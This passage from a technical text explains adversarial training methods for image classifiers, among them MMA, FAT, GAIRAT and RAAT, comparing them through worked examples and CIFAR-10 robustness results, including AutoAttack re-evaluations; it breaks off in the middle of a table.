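DDN and SuperDeepFool training rest on the intuition that training at the nearest adversarial example pushes the boundary away. Ding and colleagues started instead from the distance itself. They wrote it into the training objective and then worked out which change to the weights would increase it. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, looks for weights θ that minimise

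Σᵢ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ)) + β Σⱼ J(xⱼ)

Here i runs over the images that the network currently classifies correctly, and d(xᵢ) is the distance from image xᵢ to the boundary. The misclassified images, indexed by j, have no distance to enlarge, so they contribute an ordinary classification loss J. The constant β balances the two terms.

Training pushes the boundary away from an image only until the distance between them reaches the threshold d_max. With d_max = 1, an image at a distance of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the objective, and an image at a distance of 1 or more adds nothing. This kind of function is called a hinge. Without the threshold, the network could lower the objective indefinitely by moving the boundary further from images that were already far enough away.

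Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, also maximise distance to the decision boundary. The basic version maximises the smallest distance in the training set, while MMA training maximises the average, counting each distance only up to the threshold.

### Why a lower loss at the boundary increases the distance

Minimising this objective by gradient descent requires knowing how the distance changes with the weights. The distance formula gives this for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the distance has to be found by search, and the set of perturbations that change the predicted class varies with the weights.

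Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by using the logit margin. Let L be the negative of the correct class's logit margin, so that L is negative where the network is right, zero on the boundary and positive where it is wrong. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that moves the input x to the boundary. They prove that a suitably small gradient step that lowers L at x + δ* increases the distance from x to the boundary.

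We can see why by drawing a ball around x that just touches the boundary at x + δ*. L is negative everywhere else in the ball. If a small change to the weights makes L negative at x + δ* too, the whole ball lies inside the correct region, so the nearest boundary point must be outside it. The change has to be small because a larger one might make L positive elsewhere in the ball. The argument also assumes that the ball touches the boundary at only one point, since lowering L at just one of two contact points would leave the distance unchanged.

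The linear classifier from the first section shows the effect. Its score for class A is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the image is at (1, 1), and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68), 0.4 away. A gradient step of size 0.1 on L at the boundary point changes the weights to 3.076 and 4.068 and the constant to −4.9. The score at (1, 1) rises from 2 to 2.244 and the length of the weight vector from 5 to 5.1, so the distance from the image to the boundary increases from 0.4 to 2.244/5.1 = 0.44.

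Using the boundary point also avoids the scaling problem. A network can lower L at the original image just by scaling up all its scores, but this leaves L at zero at the boundary point, so L can become negative there only if the boundary moves.

For the L2 norm, when the functions are smooth, there is an exact formula for the rate at which the distance changes with the weights:

∇θ d = −∇θ L / ‖∇ₓ L‖, with both gradients taken at x + δ*.

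Ding and colleagues omit the minus sign from their version, but their conclusion requires it. For networks with ReLU units, whose output has kinks, they prove the weaker result that changing the weights in some direction both lowers L at the nearest point and increases the distance.

In practice, MMA training takes gradient steps on a loss at x + δ* and omits the division by ‖∇ₓ L‖. For a single image, this affects only the size of the step. In a batch, it gives more influence to images near which L changes steeply, so the training does not exactly follow the gradient of the average distance.

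### The loss that MMA training uses

The gradient of L jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and Ding and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They replaced the highest wrong score with a smooth version:

L_soft = log Σ exp(zⱼ) − z_y,

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes and y is the correct one. L_soft is never smaller than L, and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, which is 2.2 for CIFAR-10.

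L_soft is zero exactly where the correct class has a probability of one half. The other classes share the remaining half, so none of them can be more probable than the correct class. The training examples therefore lie on the decision boundary or slightly inside it, and their distance from the image is at most the true distance to the boundary. MMA training moves the boundary outwards by pushing out the surface where confidence in the correct class is 50%.

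This choice also lets the trainer use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, throughout without changing the relative influence of the examples. The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of L_soft multiplied by 1 − p_y, the total probability of the wrong classes, and this factor is one half at every training example.

### Finding the nearest example during training

MMA training needs an approximate δ* for every correctly classified image in every batch. Ding and colleagues combine PGD with a line search:

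1. Run PGD with a starting budget ε.
2. If the perturbed image is still classified correctly, search further out along the same direction, up to 1.05 times d_max.
3. If it is misclassified, search back towards the original image.
4. In either case, find the point on that line where L_soft is zero, by halving the interval ten times.

PGD searches for the highest loss within its budget, so it usually does not point toward the nearest boundary point. The line search corrects the length but not the direction. If the budget equals the distance to the boundary, the two problems have the same solution, because the highest value of L within that ball is zero and occurs where the ball touches the boundary. MMA training therefore stores the distance it finds for each image and uses it as the starting budget on the next pass through the data. As the estimates settle, PGD's direction should improve.

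For each batch, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Classify the images and separate the correct ones from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correctly classified image, look up its stored distance, run the search with that as the budget, and store the new distance.
3. Keep the perturbed image if the new distance is below d_max.
4. Add up the cross-entropy on the misclassified images at full weight, on the correctly classified images at weight 1/3, and on the perturbed images at weight 2/3.
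5. Take one gradient step on the weights.

Training still uses the unperturbed version of an image whose distance exceeds d_max. For such an image, DDN training instead shortens the perturbation to the limit and trains on the result.

### The added loss on ordinary images

Ding and colleagues added the loss on correctly classified images, weighted by 1/3, to their original objective because the method without it produced networks whose loss changed very little around each image. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it had trouble finding the nearest boundary point when the loss was this flat. Training on poor estimates of δ* then pushed the boundary away in the wrong places. The added term lowers the loss at the original image, which makes the slope towards the boundary steeper.

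They measured the problem by comparing PGD attacks made directly on the network with a larger set that also included adversarial examples made on other networks. With d_max = 32/255 and no extra loss, the network kept 53.7% accuracy at 8/255 under the direct attacks, but 46.3% under the larger set. An attack on a different network should not find weaknesses that a direct attack misses, so the 7.4-point gap meant that the gradients were misleading PGD. With the extra loss, the gap fell to 3.0 points.

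The extra loss reduced clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4%, even though it puts more weight on ordinary images. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger training attack, which shifts the focus towards robustness.

### What a fixed budget does to the distance

The same reasoning applies to standard adversarial training, which lowers the loss at a fixed budget ε instead of at the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that its effect on the distance to the boundary depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than the current distance.

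Suppose that the image can change in only one direction, by an amount δ, and that L = δ − 1. L is zero at δ = 1, so the distance to the decision boundary is 1. With a budget of 3, training minimizes L at δ = 3, where it starts at 2. Changing L to 0.5δ − 0.25 reduces that value to 1.25, which improves the training objective. But L is now zero at δ = 0.5, so the distance has halved.

Training at a budget of 3 moves the point where L reaches 2 from δ = 3 to δ = 4.5. That point lies beyond the boundary, so its position is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and this bound can grow even while the distance shrinks.

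When the budget is smaller than the distance, training increases a lower bound on the distance. The distance can still fall, but not below the new bound. In the table, the update at a budget of 0.5 moves the point where L = −0.5 from 0.5 to 0.625, while the distance falls from 1 to 0.875.

| Budget | L at the budget before | Possible update | L at the budget after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
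| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2δ − 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | δ − 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5δ − 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

An update that lowers the highest loss L within the perturbation budget is guaranteed to increase an image's distance to the decision boundary only when the budget equals that distance. This is the argument for fitting the budget to each image. MMA training does this by measuring the distance, while other methods stop PGD soon after it crosses the boundary.

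The theorem shows that a large budget can reduce distances, not that it usually does. When Ding and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a fixed L-infinity budget of 24/255, its accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. When they raised the budget gradually from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the training data, training succeeded, with 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. This fits the theorem, since the budget started out smaller than most distances.

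They also tracked the distances of 500 training images to the decision boundary in the L2 setting, using DDN with 1,000 steps. One network was trained with PGD and a budget of 2.5, and the other with MMA and d_max = 3. The average distance increased in both networks. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were closer than 0.05 to the boundary with PGD, compared with 20.4% with MMA. PGD training also left some images farther from the boundary than its budget of 2.5.

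The fixed budget had therefore mostly helped images that were easy to protect. This contrast is less general than it looks, for two reasons. A budget of 2.5 is five times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, and the theorem predicts trouble in that setting. The counts also probably include images that the networks misclassified even without an attack, because those have a distance of zero.

### Results under the original tests

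In the L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues attacked each network with ten PGD runs and with the examples that PGD had found for 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attempts failed. The number after each method's name in the table is its budget or its d_max, in units of 1/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for accuracy on ordinary images and stability within the budget.

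| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

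MMA-32 beat PGD-8 by only 0.7 points at 8/255. It was 2.9 points worse than PGD-8 at 4/255 and 6.6 points better at 16/255, as one would expect from a method designed to increase distance to the decision boundary in general rather than robustness at one budget.

MMA training's clearest advantage was that d_max needed little tuning. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while doubling the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by sixteen. No network resists perturbations of 32/255 well, and MMA training in effect ignored the images that could not reach this target.

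TRADES did better than MMA-32 at every budget up to 12/255 and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Its average over clean accuracy and all eight budgets tested was also higher, 30.5% against 29.4%, even though that average suits MMA, which is designed for unknown budgets. The TRADES network was larger, a WideResNet-34-10 compared with a WideResNet-28-4, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Ding and colleagues suggest that the two ideas could be combined.

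On MNIST, the benefit of MMA training depended on the norm. Under L-infinity, gradually raising a single budget for all images worked as well as MMA training, which uses a separate distance for each image. Under L2, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 2.76 to fool the MMA network with d_max = 6, whose clean accuracy was 97.7%. With PGD training at a budget of 4, the average perturbation was 2.53 and clean accuracy was 91.8%.

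### The AutoAttack result

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published MMA-32 network. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, so MMA training did worse on this test than the method it was meant to improve on.

Most of the drop came from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack lowers the correct class's score relative to whichever wrong class currently scores highest. A targeted attack raises the score of one chosen wrong class relative to the correct class throughout, and AutoAttack repeats this for all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack can miss the class with the nearest boundary, because that class may start with a lower score than another wrong class but catch up with the correct class faster.

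| Attack on MMA-32 at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD on the network itself, by Ding and colleagues | 50.2% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD, untargeted | 50.3% |
| PGD, including examples made on 31 other networks | 47.2% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.2% |
| FAB, targeted | 42.5% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD, targeted | 41.7% |
| All of AutoAttack | 41.4% |

Choosing targets lowered the result of the AutoAttack version of PGD by 8.5 points on this network, compared with a difference of 1.8 points on the network from Mądry and colleagues and 0.9 points on TRADES.

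The original tests were therefore weak mainly for MMA training. Ding and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 52.92% for TRADES, and AutoAttack gave 53.08% at an almost identical budget. For the network from Mądry and colleagues, the original direct PGD attacks gave 44.70% and AutoAttack gave 44.04%. Croce and Hein did not test the PGD-8 network that Ding and colleagues trained, but if its score fell by a similarly small amount, it would also be ahead of MMA-32.

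A likely reason is that the training used the same kind of search as the test. MMA training finds its examples with untargeted PGD, so it pushes the boundary away in the directions that untargeted PGD finds. Standard PGD training shares this weakness, but MMA training also had the problem of flat surroundings, which the extra loss on ordinary images only partly fixed. The remaining 3-point gap between direct attacks and attacks made on other networks was a sign that direct PGD was still missing adversarial examples.

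The way Ding and colleagues chose the final network may have made this worse. They saved several versions during training and kept the one with the largest average distance on held-out images, as measured by their own search. If the search worked badly on a version, its distances would have seemed larger than they were.

Ding and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly. On 100 test images, SPSA never succeeded where PGD had failed, so they concluded that masking was unlikely. But an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients can be too weak to reveal masking. Square Attack, the random-search part of AutoAttack, left 55.5% accuracy on the same network, so it was less effective than ordinary PGD. The targeted attacks use gradients and succeeded, so the gradients still contained useful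 information. The masking was partial and affected attacks that followed the highest-scoring wrong class.

The L2 result fell much less when retested. Croce and Hein measured 66.09% accuracy under attack for an MMA network at a budget of 0.5, almost the same as the reported 66.18%, and targeted attacks made little difference. The network was still 3.2 points less accurate than Engstrom and colleagues' PGD-trained network. On MNIST under L-infinity, the MMA network scored 91.4%, down from the reported 92.6% but higher than the 88.5% scored by Mądry and colleagues' network.

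In April 2026, RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by AutoAttack results, listed MMA-32 84th out of 99 for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity. Many higher-ranked entries used larger networks or additional training images, so the rank doesn't reflect the training method alone. The list also includes DyART, a later method that controls how the decision boundary moves during training. It reached 63.89% robust accuracy using ten million extra synthetic training images.

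These tests used only one budget per norm and did not cover 12/255 or 16/255, where MMA training had its larger gains over PGD-8. The evidence for those gains still comes from the PGD attacks that overestimated the network's accuracy at 8/255 by almost six points.

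## Setting the size of the attack for each training example

MMA training sets the size of each image's perturbation by searching for the decision boundary. Several other methods keep ordinary PGD and limit how far it moves each image. They are mainly meant to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

### What a uniform budget costs

Suppose two images lie 2/255 and 20/255 from the decision boundary. With a budget of 8/255, PGD pushes the nearer image well into another class but leaves the farther one in its own. To fit the perturbed nearer image with its original label, the network has to bend the boundary around it, and it may then misclassify ordinary images of the other class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) call this the cross-over mixture problem in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*.

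*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two classes of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1 found nearly the best line. With a budget of 4, no line could classify every perturbed point correctly, so training failed to fit some of them and produced a badly placed line.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that images of different classes in common datasets are usually more than twice the attack budget apart. A network could therefore be both accurate and robust in principle, and a perturbed image rarely matches a real image of another class. Zhang and colleagues argue that classes mix in the network's intermediate layers rather than in the images themselves.

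Large budgets can also do harm even when the network fits its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then attacked each trained version with a budget of 0.01. All three versions correctly classified more than 99% of the attacked training images, but only 69.8%, 69.1% and 66.0% of the attacked test images, respectively. In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18s with a range of uniform budgets. Each increase in the budget lowered clean accuracy further, while the gains in robust accuracy became smaller.

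### Friendly Adversarial Training

Zhang and colleagues stop PGD a set number of steps, τ, after the network first misclassifies the image. For each training image, Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT) works as follows:

1. Classify the current version of the image.
2. If the prediction is wrong and no extra steps remain, stop.
3. If the prediction is wrong and extra steps remain, use one up.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step, staying within the budget, and return to the first line.
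5. Stop in any case after K steps, usually ten.

The trainer then updates the network on the result. If PGD never crosses the boundary, the image gets the full attack. Setting τ = K gives standard adversarial training.

The linear classifier from the first section shows the effect of τ. The image is at (1, 1), the L-infinity budget is 0.8 and each step is 0.1.

| Stopping rule | End point | Score | Confidence in the wrong class |
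|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | (0.7, 0.7) | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| τ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.69 |
| τ = 3 | (0.4, 0.4) | −2.2 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary PGD, ten steps | (0.2, 0.2) | −3.6 | 0.97 |

This procedure approximates a formal objective. Among all the points within the budget where the wrong class leads by at least ρ, the trainer wants the one with the lowest loss:

minimise L(x̃, y) subject to L(x̃, y) − minₖ L(x̃, k) ≥ ρ

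With cross-entropy loss, the left side of the constraint is the gap between the highest logit and the correct class's logit, so ρ plays the same role as κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. A larger τ corresponds to a larger ρ, but the amount each step adds to the gap depends on the slope of the logits. In the example, each step adds 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error rate under attack is at most the average loss on ordinary images plus an average loss on examples chosen this way. A misclassified point counts as one error however far past the boundary it lies, so the mildest misclassified point is enough for the bound and makes it tighter than the worst point in the budget would. This justifies using mild examples, but it doesn't show that training on them produces a more robust network.

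Another argument for FAT is curriculum learning, the idea that training should start with easy examples and move on to harder ones. FAT does this without a schedule, because PGD needs more steps to cross the boundary as the boundary moves away from the training images. The average number of gradient computations per image rose during training but stayed below the fixed number used in standard adversarial training, so FAT also needs less computation. The theorem from MMA training also supports stopping PGD soon after it crosses the boundary.

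The direct evidence for the mixing problem is weaker. Zhang and colleagues plotted the outputs of a late layer in a small network for two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer. The classes overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD and much less when PGD stopped at the first error. But examples that stop near the boundary will always mix less than those that go far beyond it, so the plot doesn't show that mixing lowers clean accuracy.

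The experiments that varied τ from 0 to 10, with five runs per setting on two networks, are more informative. Clean accuracy kept falling as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose until τ was about 2 and then levelled off. Most of the distance that PGD moves examples beyond the boundary therefore reduced accuracy on ordinary images without improving measured robustness to these attacks.

### How accurate and robust the FAT networks were

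For their main results, Zhang and colleagues started with τ = 0 and raised it in stages during training. They also combined FAT with TRADES by stopping the TRADES attack early in the same way. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a test budget of about 8/255. The margin attack is PGD with the logit margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack |
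|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, training budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, training budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT with TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| FAT with TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

Compared with standard training, FAT gained two points of clean accuracy at the same robustness, or about two to four points of robustness at nearly the same clean accuracy. But the figures for standard training come from an earlier paper, so the networks may differ in more than the stopping rule.

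FAT also kept working at training budgets above about 0.06 (15/255), where standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 broke down. But above about 0.075, the FAT networks' accuracy under the margin attack fell while their accuracy under PGD kept rising. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two attacks search in different directions, and that training on one kind of example does not necessarily protect against the other.

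RobustBench lists a FAT network with 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The network was probably not trained with FAT alone, because it is a WideResNet-34-10, the architecture used for FAT combined with other methods such as TRADES. Its result held up far better under AutoAttack than MMA training's did, but its advantage in robust accuracy is small. TRADES has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on the same architecture. A larger network that Rice and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD, stopping before it overfitted, has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy.

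Sitawarin and colleagues independently developed early-stopped PGD, and their WideResNet-34-10 has 86.84% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy in the same list. A ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained with standard PGD has 87.03% clean and 49.25% robust accuracy. Early stopping again has an advantage of a point or so in robust accuracy, although the two models have different architectures.

### Raising the budget until the attack succeeds

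Cheng and colleagues' Customized Adversarial Training stores a separate budget for every image, starting at zero. On every pass through the data, PGD attacks the image with its stored budget plus 0.005. If the attack fails, the trainer keeps the larger budget, up to a limit of 8/255; otherwise the budget stays the same. The attack also supplies the training example, so the method needs almost no extra computation. The stored budget never falls, even if the boundary later moves closer to the image.

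The method also changes the label. Cheng and colleagues argue that a perfect classifier should give two tied classes a probability of one half each at the boundary, so training should not demand certainty there. They replace the label y with

ỹ = (1 − cε)y + cε · u,

where ε is the image's budget, c is 10 and u is a random set of class probabilities. At the full budget of 8/255, the correct class has a target probability of about 0.72 on average. Softening labels in this way is known as label smoothing.

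Their WideResNet reached 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under 20-step PGD, but these figures are suspect. The same network scored 61.88% under the margin attack, more than 11 points below its PGD score. Adding a margin term to the training loss raised accuracy under that attack to 71.67% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.61%. The accuracy curve also became nearly flat as the test budget grew, although a large enough budget should defeat any classifier. For comparison, the first entry in RobustBench reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

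Cheng and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. Running PGD for up to 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about two points, and adversarial examples made on undefended networks had little effect. However, more steps do not help an attack whose gradients point the wrong way, and examples from undefended networks are a weak test of a defended one. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that label smoothing can create false robustness against PGD when training uses single-step attacks and large random starting points, but it did not find this effect with PGD-based training. Customized Adversarial Training uses ten-step PGD, so the single-step result does not settle whether label smoothing gives it false robustness.

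An AutoAttack result would be much better evidence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures it was used to recheck. In the ablation on VGG-16, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, neither the individual budgets nor the softened labels alone raised robust accuracy much above standard training. Only the combination did, so the reported gain is not evidence that individual budgets help by themselves.

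### Fixed budgets for groups of images

Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training, the method of Liang and colleagues, sorts images into groups by distance. Misclassified images get no perturbation. The rest fall into three groups according to their distance as measured by DeepFool on a network with standard adversarial training:

- the nearest 40% get a budget equal to the largest distance in their group, about 5/255
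- the next 30% get their group's average distance, about 10/255
- the furthest 30% get the smallest distance in their group, about 15/255

PGD can therefore reach the boundary for images in the nearest group, but it stops before the boundary for almost all images in the furthest group. FAT never exceeds the common budget, but this method gives many images a larger budget than the 8/255 used in testing.

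To save time, Liang and colleagues in practice sort the images by their highest logit, with cut-offs at 2 and 6. On their network, images in the more distant groups did have higher top logits. But the highest logit is an even more unreliable substitute for distance than the logit margin, because adding the same constant to all ten logits would move images between groups without changing any prediction or probability.

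The labels stay the same, but a second loss term pulls the network's logits on unperturbed images towards those of a teacher network already trained with a smaller budget of 6/255. An extra term in the loss on adversarial examples penalises a high probability for the most likely wrong class.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method reached 85.32% clean accuracy and 48.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.50% and 47.67% for standard adversarial training. Its lead in robustness was 2.9 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Liang and colleagues chose the saved version of each network by its robust accuracy on the test images, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

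Nie, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training*, aim for points just inside the boundary instead of just beyond it. A small second network learns how far to move each image. On MNIST, this network brought 96.8% of images to within 0.1 of a tie in probability, while a ten-step binary search did so for 85.2% and needed more evaluations.

### What happens when the nearest images get a weaker attack

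Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the images nearest the boundary need a full attack. They define a boundary sample as an image that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. They sort the images again during training as the network changes.

Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, with misclassified images left unperturbed. They then reduced the perturbation of only the boundary samples, to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, but clean accuracy did, and a suitable small perturbation improved it. When they instead reduced the perturbation of all the other correctly classified images, robust accuracy fell sharply.

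Wang and colleagues conclude that full perturbations on boundary samples do little to make the network robust and only complicate the boundary. They attribute this to a mismatch between the input space and the network's internal representations, in which images that look alike can be far apart. They propose making the internal representation change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

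The robustness result has a simpler explanation. If a perturbation of 0.8/255 is enough to make the network misclassify an image, the network may also misclassify it at 8/255 however it is trained. Weakening the attack on that image in training would then lose no robustness. The group of such images is also probably small. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the PGD-8 network lost 17 points of accuracy between no attack and a budget of 4/255. If the loss was even across that range, only about 3.5% of test images were within 0.8/255 of the boundary. Weakening the attack on so few images should matter less than weakening it on all the others. It would be fairer to compare the result with weakening the attack on a random group of the same size.

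The full method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses an attack size of 0.8/255 for boundary samples and 8/255 for images further away. It also makes two versions of each image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the two attacked images. A consistency term trains the network to match its prediction on the blend to the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions.

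The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. Cons-AT, an earlier method, also compares attacked versions of the same image but uses the same budget for all images.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
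| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT beat standard training on both measures, although its lead in clean accuracy on the larger network was only 0.05 points. On ResNet-18, Cons-AT achieved most of the gain, and RAAT's lead over it of 0.2 to 0.3 points is about the size of the variation between runs. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, the weaker attack on boundary samples and the consistency term each improved both measures.

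Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, raised the clean accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 82.09% to 82.76% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with RAAT reached 58.53% clean accuracy and 25.65% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for standard training.

### Better robustness or a different trade-off

A smaller uniform budget also raises clean accuracy, so higher clean accuracy alone is not progress. Some of the results above seem to just trade clean accuracy against robustness. With a training budget of 8/255, FAT combined with TRADES gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy over TRADES and lost 0.6 points under PGD. With 16/255, it lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.5 under PGD. The settings of Moderate-Margin training make a similar trade-off. When Liang and colleagues raised the lower logit cut-off from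 2 to 4, which gave more images the smallest budget, clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.7% and accuracy under PGD fell from 55.6% to 52.1%.

The AutoAttack results are more favourable to RAAT and Moderate-Margin training, which improved on standard training in both respects. Those gains are probably real for the networks tested, but they are small, and both methods added other loss terms besides using individual budgets.

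Combining the two accuracies into one score does not solve the problem, because each score weights clean and robust accuracy in its own way, and a practitioner may prefer a different weighting. Wang and colleagues rank methods by the plain average of the two and also by the harmonic mean, which penalises an imbalance between them. On CIFAR-10, KD+SWA, with 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy, beats ReBAT on the plain average but loses to it on the harmonic mean.

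A better comparison would measure each method's full trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Researchers would train the standard method with a range of uniform budgets (for example, 4/255 to 12/255), TRADES with several weights on its stability term, and the new method with several values of its own settings. All models would have the same architecture, training time and extra loss terms. Researchers would use held-out images to choose which saved version of each model to test, then measure clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy on the test set over several runs. If the new method has higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, by more than the variation between runs, it improves the trade-off rather than only moving along it.

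Even then, the gain might come from the mixture of budgets and not from matching them to distance. Shuffling the budgets among the training images would test this, since it keeps the mixture the same but breaks the link with distance. If the shuffled version did equally well, measuring each image's distance would have added nothing.

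## Weighting training examples by their distance

Several of the researchers who developed FAT later tried a different approach in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). GAIRAT attacks every training image with the same budget, but gives images near the decision boundary more weight in the loss than images far from it.

They argue that a network that can't fit every training image should concentrate on the ones that shape the boundary. An ordinary ResNet-18 can fit all of CIFAR-10's training images, but even larger networks hardly reached zero error on attacked training images within 100 passes.

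Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also blame equal weights for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. During standard adversarial training, the number of images the model still classifies correctly under attack jumps when the trainer first lowers the learning rate. They think these safe images then outweigh the vulnerable ones.

"Adversarial Training and Detection Based on Distance to the Decision Boundary and Confidence" argues for explicit weights even though the cross-entropy loss is already larger for images near the boundary. Its reason is that adversarial training teaches the network to avoid large losses on attacked images, which makes the loss a poorer guide to which images matter.

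### The weight formula

GAIRAT's substitute for distance is κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify the image. An image that the network gets wrong before any attack has κ = 0, and one that survives all K steps has κ = K. The weight is

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so w lies between 0 and 1. Lowering λ puts more emphasis on vulnerable images, while a very large λ makes all the weights equal, which is standard adversarial training. The trainer divides each weight by the batch total.

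Early in training, the decision boundary changes too much for κ to be very informative, so GAIRAT begins with a warm-up period that weights all images equally. In the main experiment, the warm-up lasted for 60 of the 120 passes through the data.

With K = 10 and λ = 0, the formula simplifies to w = 1/(1 + exp(2κ − 10)). Here is a batch of five images, each of which would have a 20% share in standard training:

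| Steps until misclassification, κ | Weight | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.982 | 39.3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% |

The last image has almost no influence on the update. Its share is about one eleven-thousandth of what standard training would give it.

The weights also change fastest where the step count is least reliable. Two images that cross the boundary on the fourth and ninth steps may be equally far from it but get weights of 0.88 and 0.0003. The algorithm also doesn't check the prediction after the last step, so an image that crosses on the tenth step gets the same κ as one that never crosses.

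### The original results and the rescaled attack

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested GAIRAT on a WideResNet-32-10 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255. With the best network saved in each run, GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower, at 85.75%. Under a stronger version of PGD with five random starts of 40 steps each, GAIRAT reached 55.61%, compared with 51.28% for standard adversarial training. Running PGD for up to 100 steps made little further difference.

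The paper's appendix includes a worrying result, in which a ResNet-18's accuracy fell to around 40% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that this also happened with standard training, and attribute it to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, looked for a weakness in the gradients. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone to exclude the effect of extra training data. Their only change to PGD was to multiply the network's logits by 10 before computing the loss, which leaves every prediction the same but changes the direction in which the attack moves.

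| Training | 20-step PGD, usual | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 | Five-start PGD, usual | Five-start PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
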